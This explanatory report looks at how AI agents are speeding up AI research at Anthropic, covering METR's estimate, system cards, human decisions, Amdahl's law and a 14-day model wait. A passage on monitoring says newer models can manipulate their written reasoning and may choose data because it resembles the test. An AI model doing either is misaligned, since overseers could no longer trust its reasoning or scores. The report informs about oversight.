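### An outside estimate of the effect

Companies hand work to agents to build better models sooner, so whether they achieve this matters more than how much work they hand over. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers spent eleven weeks using Anthropic's internal data to try to measure any speedup, and interviewed about 15 employees.

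METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

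Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

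That is much less than the other figures from the same company might suggest:

| What someone measured at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Research staff's median estimate of their own output, March 2026 | About 4 times | Working without AI |
| Pace of improvement on well-defined tasks, October 2026 | About 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

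The periods and baselines differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is smaller for measures closer to the finished model. Some of the extra code is presumably for work that nobody would have bothered with before, such as long-postponed repairs, and some of the extra experiments must fail.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, to avoid disclosing anything that might help other developers move faster. Competitors would want data recipes and training settings, so a detailed account of how much data curation and tuning agents do at a leading company is unlikely to appear soon unless a law requires it.

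### What the system cards conclude

AI companies publish a system card, a long report on tests and risks, with each major model. Anthropic's cards assess whether the model can automate AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and that it didn't cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, similarly reports that the model remained well below the company's researchers and engineers in ability and sped up internal research in line with existing trends.

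These verdicts are compatible with METR's estimate, because a model that takes over enough of each person's work can nearly double a team's speed without being able to replace anyone on it. A card that reports only that a model can't replace a researcher therefore leaves out much of the model's effect.

In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about 2" would have given readers a better idea of what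 Anthropic believed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes further and accuses Anthropic of gaslighting readers about one of its threat models for autonomous AI.

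### Which decisions people keep

OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic similarly says people still pick the problems worth working on, decide which results to believe, and recognise when to give up on an approach.

OpenAI describes who decides at present, while Anthropic describes what people are still better at and calls this an advantage "for now". If a company keeps a decision for people only because they make it better, it has a reason to hand the decision over as soon as a model can make it equally well. A decision to deploy a system may stay with people for other reasons, such as responsibility for the consequences.

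In data work, setting research priorities would include deciding which skills a new model needs and how much each benchmark counts. Judging results would include deciding whether a half-point gain from a new filter is real. Neither list includes the many smaller choices in between, such as which documents to inspect or which learning rate to try next. Agents can make more of these choices without changing the formal division of work, and the companies' current figures would hardly show the shift.

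### Does routine work drive progress?

Anthropic argues that agents could greatly speed up AI development even if they never learn to choose good goals. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If agents do nearly all of that, people can spend most of their time choosing directions, and each person can direct far more research. Anthropic estimates that choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work.

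The opposing view is that choosing goals and trusting results will limit progress, however fast the rest becomes. Computer scientists know the arithmetic behind this as Amdahl's law. If agents do a share $f$ of a project's work $s$ times as fast, and the other parts take as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

If coding takes half of a project's time and agents do it 52 times as fast, the whole project finishes 1.96 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only double its speed. If agents could speed up 91 percent of the work, the limit would be about 11 times. So the disagreement is largely about how much of the time goes to work that agents can't yet speed up.

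Waiting for experiments slows this work, as does the need for human judgement. The standard test for SmolLM3, for instance, took a day and a half on eight chips, and writing a data filter in five minutes instead of a day doesn't shorten the training run. An agent can help by running more tests at once, but only if the company has enough chips. OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other obstacles shrink, and the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time.

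Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two years later, agents write most of Anthropic's code, but in Epoch AI's InnovationEval they could not match a published method they had not seen.

The evidence so far favours Anthropic's argument in the short term. Its models seem to be improving about twice as fast, even though people at the company still choose the goals. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Curation and tuning should benefit more than most research because they are mostly repeated trials with a numerical score and rarely need a fundamentally new idea.

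But METR's estimate concerns well-defined tasks, where an agent's improvements are easiest to measure. Benchmark scores may be rising faster partly because agents are good at raising benchmark scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from the same estimate that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without people, is less than a year away. He calls this extrapolation naive, and it would require agents to take over the decisions on which there is the least evidence.

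Checking whether AI output can be trusted is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now has Claude check every proposed change first. In a retrospective review, it found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to depend increasingly on "confidence in monitoring". Companies check agents partly by reading the reasoning that the agents write down as they work. The newest models can manipulate this text, and can sometimes complete long tasks without writing any. This makes an agent's notes weaker evidence of whether it chose a dataset for a good reason or because the dataset resembles the test, so repeated training runs and hidden benchmarks matter more.

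### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment. The essay also proposes laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

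A new model can affect its successor as soon as researchers let it write training code or select data. The two-week wait gives the company time to find faults in the model before that happens. This is long enough to run many tests of behaviour, but perhaps not to find faults that appear only in long projects.

The effect on the pace of research is probably modest. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and version 5.2 followed about ten weeks later. At that rate, researchers would go without the newest model for about a fifth of the time between releases, and they could use the previous one in the meantime.

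OpenAI's experience suggests that researchers would switch to other models. In August, it restricted experiments on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to such models in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved most of their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI's restriction applied to models that researchers were training, while Anthropic's rule applies to models they use as assistants, but switching assistants should be at least as easy.

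Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.
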